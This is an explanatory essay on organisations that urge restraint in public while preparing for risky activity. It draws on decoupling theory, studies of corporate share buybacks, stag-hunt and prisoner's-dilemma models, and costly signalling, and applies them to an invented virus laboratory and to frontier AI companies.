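# Organisations that urge caution in public while preparing for riskier activity

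## What counts as a gap between public caution and internal preparation

Organisations sometimes call publicly for restraint in a risky activity while building their own ability to carry it out. A government may back a treaty against a class of weapons while keeping a research programme on them, or a company may ask for rules on a technology while hiring staff to expand it. Critics have accused states, scientists, tobacco and oil companies, banks and, over the past decade, the companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) of doing this. They usually call it hypocrisy, which implies both that the words and the preparations differ and that the people responsible acted in bad faith. It is often easy to find evidence of a difference, but much harder to find evidence of bad faith.

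*Public caution* is an organisation's open call for restraint, delay, limits or rules on a risky activity. *Internal preparation* is the money, staff, equipment, research or plans that make the organisation more ready to carry out that activity. An organisation that pursues both at the same time is on a *dual track*, whatever its reasons.

Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018), in *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy*, make much the same distinction for people and firms that say one thing and do another. They argue that the mismatch is a neutral fact about behaviour and does not by itself establish anything about motive or character. Hypocrisy is one explanation an audience may give, meaning that the speaker has claimed an unearned moral benefit, such as trust or the right to judge others.

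### An invented laboratory

Suppose the director of Tarn, a virus laboratory, publishes a letter on 3 March asking every laboratory in the field for a two-year halt to experiments that make bird flu viruses spread more easily between mammals. On 20 March Tarn orders the sealed cabinets and air filters it would need for those experiments, with delivery in fourteen months.

Tarn is on a dual track because the director speaks for the laboratory, the order makes the laboratory readier to do the work, and the order falls within the two years the letter covers.

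A company does not take on a public position just because some of its staff hold one. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that ever become necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Senior executives were among them, which makes the distinction between staff and company less clear, but they signed as individuals.

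Timing can be just as hard to judge. If Tarn had bought its cabinets five years before the letter and left them in storage ever since, it would have old capacity but very little current preparation. If it had also kept a trained team and a maintenance budget, it would still be preparing. It is probably fairest to treat a call for restraint with no end date as standing until the organisation openly withdraws it.

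### Five readings of the same facts

The letter and the purchase order do not reveal why Tarn did both, and at least five accounts fit them.

The worst possibility is deception. Tarn's director may want only rival laboratories to halt. If they stop for two years while Tarn equips itself, Tarn gains an advantage over them, and even if nobody stops, the letter gives Tarn a reputation for responsibility. In *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, the philosopher Rossi calls this vice pretentiousness, which means knowingly misrepresenting oneself as better than one is, or as committed to values that others prize, to gain some advantage.

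But a director who sincerely wants the halt may also doubt that it will happen. Suppose talks between the laboratories collapse after a year. If Tarn has already ordered its cabinets, it waits two more months for them, rather than fourteen while others work. Ordering early is hedging, which means preparing for restraint to fail while still preferring that it succeed. If the halt holds, a hedging laboratory leaves the cabinets in their crates.

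The director may have written, in the letter's fourth paragraph, that Tarn would stop once the six other laboratories working on these viruses had agreed to stop. This is a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back only if a stated condition is met. If only four laboratories have agreed by 20 March, Tarn has not broken its promise. A laboratory can hedge and make a conditional commitment at the same time, because hedging concerns what it is preparing for and a conditional commitment concerns what it promised. The promise means less when the condition is unlikely to be met. Six named laboratories might all agree to stop, but a promise to stop once every country has passed a law commits Tarn to almost nothing.

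Seventeen days is a short time but long enough for a change of view, since a new study might persuade Tarn's board on 12 March that the risk is smaller than the director had thought. When a change of view benefits whoever makes it, outsiders find it hard to judge. Rossi gives the example of Petroleum Polly, a new geology graduate who tells a friend that working for an oil company would be deeply immoral, then learns that the starting salary is $500,000. Within weeks she has taken the job, explaining that the science is less clear than she had thought. The salary may merely have prompted her to read more, in which case she has honestly changed her mind, or it may have biased her reading without her noticing, in which case she is deceiving herself about her reasons. An organisation raises a further problem because its old statements stay published. If Tarn's board drops the director's position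 but leaves the letter on the website, the laboratory keeps getting credit for a view it no longer holds, and this looks more like deception with every month it says nothing.

Finally, Tarn may not have a single view. The director may have written the letter without consulting the head of research, who placed the order from a budget that the board had approved a year earlier. Effron and colleagues give the example of a marketing team that praises its firm's environmental record without fully knowing what harm the firm's products do. Sometimes both departments know the facts and disagree, or the leadership cannot satisfy two groups together, so it says in public what one wants to hear and funds what the other wants to do. Organisation theorists call a lasting split between formal policy and actual practice *decoupling*.

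Hypocrisy is not a sixth account, partly because philosophers disagree about what it is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) distinguishes two traditions. In one, which is long-standing, hypocrites are pretenders who advocate principles they do not hold in order to mislead. In the other, they are people who seek exceptions for themselves. If Tarn is deceiving, it is a hypocrite in the first sense. If it is hedging, it becomes a hypocrite only when its director condemns a rival for ordering the same cabinets, because it is then seeking an exception for itself, even though it is not pretending about the halt.

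Several of the five accounts may be true at once. For example, one department may be hedging while another has changed its mind. Finding out which are true requires evidence beyond the letter itself, from meeting minutes, contracts and witnesses.

### Why scope matters

The question of why Tarn's words and preparations differ arises only if they do differ, and that depends on what the director asked for and whom the director asked.

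A laboratory can call for every laboratory to stop without promising to stop alone. The director may think that a joint halt would make the world safer, but that a halt by Tarn alone would merely pass the work to less careful people. Rossi supplies the premise for a serious objection to this defence. He argues that anyone who judges that an agent ought not to do something is committed to the same judgement about every agent in relevantly similar circumstances, including themselves. The objection is that if laboratories ought to stop, then Tarn, as a laboratory, ought to stop too.

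Stopping when every other laboratory stops has different results from stopping alone, so the two cases are not "relevantly similar circumstances". The director is consistent if she holds that no laboratory, whether Tarn or a rival, need stop until all of them do. She can no longer use this defence once she blames a rival for continuing. Nor can she use it if she wrote that the experiments are wrong whoever performs them and whatever others do, because that claim implies that Tarn should stop without waiting for the others.

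Scope also includes which activities the call for caution covers. A halt to experiments that make bird flu more transmissible does not cover vaccine tests or the sequencing of viruses from dead birds. If Tarn expands that work during the two years, people may have good reason to worry, but the expansion does not conflict with the letter. Similarly, cabinets that would serve equally well for vaccine tests are weaker evidence of preparation than cabinets useful only for the halted experiments.

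People tend to interpret someone's words more broadly or narrowly to suit what they already think of the speaker. Effron and colleagues discuss William Bennett, a former US education secretary and the editor of *The Book of Virtues*, who gambled away $1.4 million in two months. His detractors said he had preached virtue while practising vice, and his defenders pointed out that he had never specifically preached against gambling. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is more general, and Effron and colleagues suggest that each side may have picked the level of generality that gave it the answer it wanted. A reviewer can guard against this by writing down what the speaker asked for, of whom and for how long, before looking at what the speaker did.

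The employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that it concerned mechanisms for later use and did not call for a change in the pace of development now. An engineer could therefore sign the statement and continue training models without contradicting it.

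Two other kinds of conduct resemble a dual track but do not count as one. The first is denying a known risk. If Tarn's director announces that the experiments are harmless while an internal memo estimates the odds of an escape, the public statement conflicts with what the laboratory knows, but no one at Tarn has called for restraint. This is the familiar charge against tobacco companies, and it may well be more serious than a dual track, but it requires different evidence. The second is breaking a rule that the organisation never advocated. If Tarn ignores a regulation on laboratory waste that it has never mentioned in public, it has broken the rule, perhaps criminally, but it has not contradicted any caution it urged.

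### Kinds of evidence

Different researchers would learn different things about Tarn. A game theorist could work out whether a laboratory that sincerely wants a halt would ever order cabinets, but not whether Tarn is sincere. An experimenter could put volunteers in a similar position and measure how often they keep pledges they could break without penalty, or how harshly onlookers judge those who break them. A historian with access to Tarn's letters, or to a former employee willing to talk, could find out what its leaders told one another at the time, though usually years too late to change anything. Tarn's policies and published reports would show the wording of its commitments and when it changed that wording. Spending data would show the size and date of its preparations but not their purpose. Only an inspector on the premises could see whether the cabinets were in use that day.

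### How a company builds, uses and releases a frontier model

In AI the preparations are less tangible than cabinets. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights by running the model on examples and using an algorithm to adjust them to reduce its errors.

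The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how companies develop a model in stages. After collecting and cleaning the data, the company begins *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains broad information but is not specialised for any particular task. In post-training, the company prepares it for use through further training on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it search the web or run code. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

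*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without any public release. External deployment makes the model available to customers, usually through a website or a programming interface. Some companies also publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it.

A company can restrain each of these steps separately, so scope matters as much for an AI company as for Tarn. A company that pauses pretraining can continue post-training, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models. A company that delays a release can keep using the model internally.

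That last possibility deserves the most attention because internal deployment is itself a form of preparation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes a model in development, which is not yet used for work, from an internally deployed one, which is. Staff often use versions that lack the usual refusals and comply with any request. They may also let the model read the company's private code or launch training runs, permissions no outside customer would get. One of the main uses of internally deployed models is AI research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that his company's model Claude plays a very active part in designing the next Claude, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has set March 2028 as the goal for a fully automated AI researcher. A company can therefore hold a model back from the public and still use it to build the successor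 faster.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and some never to be released. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues find that developers increasingly use highly capable models in-house to automate research, with little outside oversight. A public release brings user reports, independent tests, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal use brings none of these, as Kwon and Casper point out, and outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. At American nuclear plants, by contrast, the regulator keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to the monitoring data.

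## Why organisations separate what they say from what they do

Tarn could have published its letter and ordered its cabinets without anyone meaning to mislead. Sociologists have studied gaps between stated policy and daily work since at least the 1970s, mostly in schools, hospitals and large companies. Several of their explanations don't require any intent to deceive.

### Policies adopted for the sake of legitimacy

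The classic account is Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Earlier theorists had mostly assumed that organisations write rules and create departments to coordinate work, but researchers kept finding rules that staff broke and decisions that nobody carried out. Meyer and Rowan therefore looked for a reason to have formal policies even if the policies coordinated nothing.

Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations separate what they say from what they do to gain legitimacy, which means that outsiders accept them as proper organisations of their kind. Laws, professions and public opinion determine what a respectable organisation is expected to have, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the arrangements work. An organisation that adopts the expected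 arrangements can more easily borrow money, attract donations and defend itself against a charge of negligence, even if the arrangements do nothing for its work.

The organisation still has work to do, and general rules often fit particular cases badly, as when a government curriculum does not suit the pupils in a class. Some expected activities only cost money, such as a bus route that the company must run with hardly any passengers. Different outsiders may also expect incompatible things. Managers would damage the work by enforcing every rule, and inspecting it closely would create a public record of how far it departs from the rules.

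Meyer and Rowan consider four responses to outside rules that do not fit an organisation's work, and find each one incomplete. The organisation could refuse the rules, but it would lose the support that comes with them. It could follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, but staff and clients would grow disillusioned. It could admit that the rules do not fit, but this would discredit it. It could promise to reform, but this would concede that its present arrangements are not legitimate. Organisations tend instead to keep the policy and stop checking the work against it, which is called decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting awkward figures. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals undertake to treat patients, not to cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates.

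An organisation can separate what it says from what it does without anyone lying. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and the outsiders who could check, such as trustees and accrediting agencies, tend to accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", since people committed to the policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. At Tarn, a safety committee might endorse the director's letter in good faith without asking to see the equipment orders.

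Decoupling should be most common where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but judging what a school, a government bureau or a research unit has produced is much harder. Tarn is a research unit, so on this account a gap between its policy and its work would be unsurprising.

### Talk that makes the opposite action easier

Meyer and Rowan describe policy and work becoming disconnected. The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson proposed that the two can be connected, but in opposite directions. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986), he starts with an organisation facing inconsistent demands that no single course of action can satisfy. It can set up departments that disagree with each other, and offer talk to one audience, decisions to another and products to a third. Brunsson calls this hypocrisy, but he uses the word descriptively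 and thinks the practice serves a useful purpose. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), which draws on a decade of studies and interviews with managers, he argues that ideology and action can conflict systematically and that this conflict can help the organisation survive.

Suppose Tarn depends on a health ministry that fears an escape and on a research foundation that pays for results. Tarn can satisfy the ministry with the letter and the foundation with the cabinets. The letter also makes the ministry less likely to object to the order for the cabinets, so a stronger letter makes the order easier to place. If Brunsson is right, a strong call for caution may be a sign that the caller is about to go ahead with riskier work, even when outsiders expect it to hold back.

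Actions can also compensate for talk. *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency* introduces the term "reverse coupling" for actions that counteract ambitious statements by managers. For example, Tarn's head of research might bring the order forward because the letter had alarmed the foundation.

### Policies carried out to no effect

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, think researchers have concentrated too much on policies that organisations fail to carry out. Growing demands for accountability and transparency have put more pressure on organisations to make practice match policy. They argue that a different gap, between means and ends, has become more common and more consequential. An organisation with this gap does what it said it would do, but the link between its actions and its goal is unclear.

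Tarn's staff might complete a forty-page safety form before every experiment without anyone knowing whether the forms prevent escapes. Tarn would then have carried out its policy in full, but may be no safer. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to become more complicated internally, reform themselves constantly and often divert resources from their core goals.

An AI company could run every test listed in its safety policy without knowing whether the tests would detect the capability it fears. A critic who checks only whether the company kept its promises would miss this. The company would not be on a dual track, because it did what it said it would, but its compliance would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

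### Share buybacks that firms announced and did not make

Most early evidence for decoupling came from case studies, because it is hard to observe the inner workings of many organisations at once. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, avoided this problem by studying a policy they could check against figures.

In a share buyback, a company returns cash to investors by buying its own shares. In the 1980s, large investors increasingly worried that managers were not accountable to them and might spend spare cash on expansion or perks. A company that announced a buyback looked disciplined, and its share price usually rose. But a buyback plan states only how many shares the company may buy, not when, so managers can buy few or none after the board approves it and keep control of the cash.

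Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. They followed purchases for five years after each adoption. For each year, they divided the number of shares a company bought by the number available to buy under the plan that year. Because companies that adopt plans may differ from those that do not, the researchers first modelled which companies adopted one, then used the result to correct their estimates of which companies carried it out.

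They do not report the percentage of plans that companies abandoned, but in an average year with a plan open, companies bought only 9% of the available shares. A company that bought 9% of the remainder every year would still have about 62% of its plan unbought after five years, close to the average shortfall of 57% on the companies' earlier plans.

Companies bought back less of their own stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured power by the chief executive's length of service relative to the directors', the proportion of directors appointed after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also bought back less when they shared directors with companies that had left buybacks unfinished, and this effect was larger under powerful chief executives.

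Past conduct mattered too, even under a different policy. Many companies had adopted long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to tie executives' pay to performance, but in 54% of those plans they had never granted any shares. Companies that had left more of their incentive plans unused later bought back fewer shares. A record of unfinished buybacks predicted this less strongly. Westphal and Zajac conclude that managers learn, from other boards and from experience, that they can get credit for a policy without carrying it out.

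The effects are fairly small, although Westphal and Zajac regard these as strong predictors. The model puts yearly purchases about 2 percentage points lower at a company whose directors link it only to firms that bought nothing than at one whose directors link it only to firms that completed their buybacks. The average is 9 percent. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power lowers yearly purchases by less than half a percentage point. An investor could not have used these results to confidently predict which companies would break their word.

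In the simplest version of the model, companies bought back less of their stock when pension funds, banks and other institutions owned more of it. This is surprising because such investors had been among those pressing for buybacks. The link weakens once the model includes more interactions. If it is real, it fits Meyer and Rowan's claim that outsiders often demand a policy and then fail to check that it is carried out.

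The influence of powerful chief executives is harder to explain innocently, because it suggests that unfinished buybacks served somebody's interests. Westphal and Zajac adjusted for cash flow, debt, share returns and other financial conditions, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain the pattern. But they could not observe what managers intended when they announced the buybacks. A board might sincerely plan to buy shares and then need the cash for a lawsuit or a price war. Intent matters legally as well as morally. According to *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, deliberately announcing a larger buyback than the company expects to make is illegal, but the likely rise in the share price gives companies a reason to do it.

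Some evidence also supports Brunsson's idea that talk can make the opposite action easier. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied incentive plans at over 400 companies across ten years. Their analysis suggests that announcing incentive plans without carrying them out could raise share prices and also deter reforms that would have reduced chief executives' control over their boards.

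Interviews can reveal more about motives than share data can. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that companies under identical pressures decoupled what they said from what they did for different reasons. Where outsiders knew much less than the company did, managers decoupled intentionally, depending on how they saw their interests. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, decoupling emerged without a plan and depended on how far managers agreed about the situation. Seventeen companies are too few to show how often each happens, but the study suggests asking how much outsiders could see of Tarn and whether they all wanted the same thing from it.

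### Statements that may pull practice after them

A gap between words and practice may also be a step towards better practice. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue this about corporate social responsibility (CSR), companies' efforts to meet duties to society beyond profit. They argue that what an organisation says about itself can change what it does, so they reject the view that only action counts. When a company announces a goal it cannot yet meet, its employees can cite the goal and its critics can measure the company against it. On this view, *aspirational talk*, or statements that run ahead of practice, can be useful even if the company never fully lives up to them.

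This defence has limits, some of which its proponents accept. *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021) distinguishes talk that explores a goal from talk that formulates, implements or evaluates one, and describes the link between talk and action as precarious. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) warns that when managers keep repeating an ambition to persuade themselves, employees may be interested at first but lose interest as the tension with practice grows. Overly harsh criticism could also weaken the effect. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2020) observe that inconsistencies of all sorts now attract moral judgement, and a company that expects accusations of hypocrisy may stop announcing ambitious goals.

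Decoupling and aspirational talk both predict a gap between words and actions on the day the statement appears, so they can be distinguished only by what the organisation does later. If Christensen and his colleagues are right about Tarn, its spending on the halted experiments should fall faster after the letter than spending at similar laboratories that published nothing. Staff should also be able to point to orders that managers refused because of the letter. If Meyer and Rowan are right, the gap should last, and no one at Tarn should show much interest in measuring it. Brunsson's theory implies that the letter makes the spending easier, so spending should rise more at Tarn than at the laboratories that published nothing, or at least meet less opposition.

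The comparison with silent laboratories is essential. A laboratory that already planned to wind down the experiments could easily call for a halt, and the letter would not be the cause of its later restraint.

The buyback study supports the decoupling explanation, since five years was plenty of time for firms to carry out the buybacks they had announced, and they mostly did not. But aspirational talk is probably less likely to change practice with buybacks than in other areas, because buybacks require managers to give up cash and few employees have any reason to push for them.

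Support for aspirational talk comes from settings that suit it better. Lisa Koep interviewed CSR professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States, and Emerald Publishing's *Tweet this* reports her finding that public statements trigger action inside companies and make them more accountable to outsiders. One executive called such statements a "commitment device". But CSR professionals have an obvious interest in believing this, and their accounts do not show what their companies would have done had they said nothing. *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, by Penttilä, traces how CSR goals became tied to strategy documents over time. A goal that gets into the strategy is presumably more likely to get a budget, but a case study also cannot easily show what would have happened otherwise.

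### Which organisations will do it

Meyer and Rowan's theory is mainly about differences between environments. It implies that decoupling will be more common among research laboratories than among car makers, but it gives little reason to suspect Tarn more than its neighbour, because laboratories in the same field face much the same expectations. The theory can also be made to fit almost any result afterwards, since a laboratory can be said to have conformed to outside expectations if its practice matches its policy and to have decoupled if it doesn't.

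Westphal and Zajac's work is a partial exception, because it identifies features that an outsider could check in advance. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), their earlier study of executive pay, found that unused plans were especially common at companies with powerful chief executives and poor past performance. It also found that early adopters were more likely to use their plans, while later adopters may have mainly wanted legitimacy. If the same is true of calls for restraint, the first laboratory to ask for a halt deserves more trust than the tenth, but the pattern may not apply to virus research.

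All these theories are also better at explaining why an organisation yields to outside pressure than why it would ask for limits that nobody had yet demanded, or for limits on its competitors. Limits on competitors might benefit the organisation even if calling for them did nothing for its legitimacy.

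## Why a competitor may call for restraint and prepare to race

Even if its members agree, it has no audience to please and it truly wants a halt, an organisation may call for restraint while preparing to race because it does not fully trust a competitor. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much trust a halt requires and how preparation changes that amount.

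### How much trust a halt requires

Suppose Tarn has one competitor, a virus laboratory called Brack. Each can restrain, by not doing the bird flu experiments, or race, by doing them as fast as possible. Each must choose without knowing the other's choice. The table shows Tarn's points for each outcome, which cover everything its leaders care about, including grants, prestige and the danger of an escape. Brack's points are the same with the names swapped.

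| | Brack restrains | Brack races |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Tarn races | 3 | 2 |

Tarn does best, with 4, when both restrain. Racing alone would win it the grants but might also cause an escape, so it gets 3. If both race, they split the grants and add to the danger, so each gets 2. If Tarn alone restrains, it gets 0, because Brack takes the grants and Tarn still faces the danger.

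Tarn should therefore do whatever it expects Brack to do. Let *p* be the probability the director assigns to Brack restraining. If Tarn restrains, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 4*p*. If Tarn races, its average is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraining is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

If Tarn's director puts the chance that Brack will restrain at 60%, she expects 2.4 points from restraining and 2.6 from racing. She therefore races, even though she prefers a joint halt to every other outcome. Brack's director makes the same calculation and knows that Tarn's director is making it, so doubt in one laboratory creates doubt in the other. A joint halt and a joint race are both equilibria, meaning that neither laboratory could gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after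 hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes the choice as one between trust and a sure gain.

The threshold depends on only two differences in the table. If Brack races, Tarn loses 2 points by trusting it (0 instead of 2). If Brack restrains, Tarn loses 1 point by spoiling the halt (3 instead of 4). The threshold is the loss from misplaced trust divided by the sum of the two losses, which is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3.

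### What preparation buys

If Tarn orders its cabinets, it can catch up sooner if Brack breaks the halt, so the value of restraining alone rises from 0 to 1. Restraining now gives an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, against 2 + *p* for racing, and the threshold falls to 1/2. Hedging in this way makes restraint more likely. The director who puts Brack's chance of restraining at 60% will now keep to the halt, which she would not have done without the cabinets.

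But the cabinets may also help Tarn pull ahead. Suppose they raise the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 4 as well. Racing then gives an average of 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Restraint gives 1 + 3*p*, which is at least as large only when *p* = 1. Tarn will restrain only if it is certain that Brack will, and even then it would do equally well by racing.

Preparation can therefore support a halt if it mainly helps a laboratory that has fallen behind, or destroy it if it mainly helps one that is breaking away. A contract that lets Tarn call for fast delivery only after another laboratory has resumed the experiments would mostly protect it against being left behind. Installed cabinets and a trained team would be just as useful for getting a head start. They would also help Tarn in an open race. If they raised its payoff there from 2 to 3, while the payoffs for restraining alone and racing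 alone were 1 and 3, the threshold would go back up to 2/3, cancelling the effect of the hedge.

Brack's reaction matters too. If Brack knows Tarn could catch up within weeks, racing alone is worth less to Brack, perhaps 2 instead of 3, and Brack's own threshold falls to 1/2. But if Brack thinks the cabinets are meant to give Tarn a head start, it will expect Tarn to race and will race itself. A laboratory that is only hedging therefore has a good reason to tell its competitor what it has bought and why. Secret cabinets cannot deter anyone, and they look much worse if the competitor finds out.

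In some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. The original table becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the score for racing alone is changed to 5. Racing then gives an average of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and restraining would match it only if *p* were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even a director who was sure that Brack would restrain would race, for 5 points instead of 4. Brack would reason the same way, so both would race and get 2 points when they could have had 4.

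### Which game AI companies are playing

By mid-2026 people commonly described the AI industry as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company that slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are also true of Tarn and Brack in the original table, where enough trust leads to a halt. The dispute is over whether a company would rather race alone than join a halt.

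*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that companies have reason to race because the first to reach advanced capabilities might capture the whole market. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about countries. It sets each country's payoff equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that slows down alone loses. But this payoff leaves out the danger of AI systems that nobody can control, which the paper treats as a problem for later. If a country's leaders thought that racing carried a serious chance of disaster for themselves, they might well prefer a joint halt.

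In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the answer depends on the danger. The paper models two firms that care only about their own profits. At every moment, each chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Each earns more when its own system improves and less when its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than full-speed development. Whenever the more advanced system is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and that risk never falls as the gap widens.

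When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, which resembles the original game between Tarn and Brack. In pacing, firms that are level with each other develop no faster than safety allows. At high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium. Faster safety progress and greater patience also favour pacing. However, when the risk grows steadily with the distance, even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

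The mathematics also implies that two firms whose systems just match the state of safety would both be better off pacing if the yearly risk from racing exceeds the profit growth they would give up by slowing down. If racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, each firm gives up 5 percentage points of growth by pacing. Pacing is then better for both once the risk passes about 5% a year, though each may still be tempted to pull ahead. Nobody has measured the real risk, so two companies with the same prospects but different estimates of it could sincerely disagree about whether they would both be better off pacing.

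### Asking for a rule

A laboratory that would race whatever its competitor did can still sincerely want a law against racing. In the version where racing alone has a payoff of 5, a fine of 3 on any laboratory that races would cut the payoff of racing from 5 to 2 if the competitor restrains, and from 2 to −1 if it races. Restraining, with payoffs of 4 and 0, would then be better in both cases. Until the law passes, Tarn races, even if its director is lobbying the health ministry for it.

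Competition law gives companies another reason to ask for a rule. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a proposal under which AI companies would hire the same outside auditor and promise to pause certain work if a competitor's model failed the auditor's tests. Competition authorities could challenge these promises because they might work like an agreement between competitors to limit output. A pause required by law would not carry that risk.

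But a rule can also serve its advocate at a competitor's expense. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply until its competitors go bankrupt, losing money now in the hope of uncertain profits later. A firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit immediately, even if they all stay in business, because they produce less and the price goes up. It may not have to spend much either. In the paper's example, a compulsory product standard shuts out competitors and costs the leading firm almost nothing.

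The standard can increase the leading firm's profits even if it raises that firm's costs. Suppose it adds £1 to the leading firm's average cost per unit and £5 to that of its smaller competitors, which cut production until the market price rises by £2. The leading firm then makes £1 more on every unit it sells. Under some conditions, even a rule that raises every existing firm's costs equally can increase their profits, provided newcomers cannot easily enter the market.

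The theory may apply less often than it seems. Coate and Kleit, in a later working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agree that raising rivals' costs can work in principle. But the facts of two well-known cases they checked did not meet the theory's requirements, and they concluded that its practical uses are "extremely limited". A firm's potential to profit from a rule is therefore weak evidence that it does profit, and even weaker evidence that it asked for the rule for that reason.

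Self-interested advocates can usually find allies. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle drew on the history of American laws against selling alcohol. According to a summary by the Independent Institute, a US think tank, Baptists supported the bans because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers, who sold it illegally, supported them because the bans raised their incomes. Yandle wrote that industry wants regulators to protect it from competition, new technology and losses, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025). A carefully written regulation can provide this protection while the public believes that the rule serves only the public interest.

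Tarn's director could be either a bootlegger or a Baptist. Suppose she asks for a law that bans the bird flu experiments in any laboratory without sealed cabinets of a certain grade. The request makes sense if she fears an escape, but it makes just as much sense if she wants to beat Brack. Tarn has already ordered the cabinets and Brack cannot afford them, so under the law only Tarn could run the experiments. She might also have both motives, in which case the question of which is the real one may have no answer.

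Offering the director alternatives might reveal her motive, which reading the proposed law would not. If she fears an escape, she should be willing to accept a complete ban that also stops Tarn, or a public fund that buys cabinets for Brack. Either would defeat her purpose if she wants to race alone. The test is imperfect because a sincere director might oppose the fund for spreading dangerous work to another site. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude".

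### Cheap talk and costly signals

When both racing and restraint are equilibria, as in the original table, each laboratory needs a reason to believe that the other will show restraint. The director's letter gives Brack little reason to believe this of Tarn, because she would send it whether Tarn planned to restrain itself or to race. Tarn gains from Brack's restraint either way, scoring 4 points instead of 0 if it restrains itself and 3 instead of 2 if it races.

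A competitor's public call for restraint is *cheap talk*, meaning that the competitor loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Such talk can still have some value. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think that officials who consistently stress the same goals for a long time can slightly change what rivals believe, even though the rivals know that diplomats have strategic reasons for what they say.

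A *costly signal* is more convincing because an insincere speaker would lose something by sending it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. Two of them, instalment costs and reducible costs, come from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

An organisation *ties its hands* when it arranges to lose something if it breaks its word. Tarn could sign a contract to return the ministry's grant if it does the experiments within two years. It would lose nothing as long as it kept the promise. Governments and companies more often stake their reputations, for example by publicly committing to test their AI models before release.

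*Sunk costs* are paid at the start and can't be recovered. Tarn could pay for an outside safety audit before publishing the letter, for example. *Instalment costs* are paid later and can't be avoided, like the salary of an inspector whom Tarn hires for the full two years. In Quek's own example, which combines the two, a country that builds a military base abroad to show that it will defend an ally pays once for the building and then every year for upkeep.

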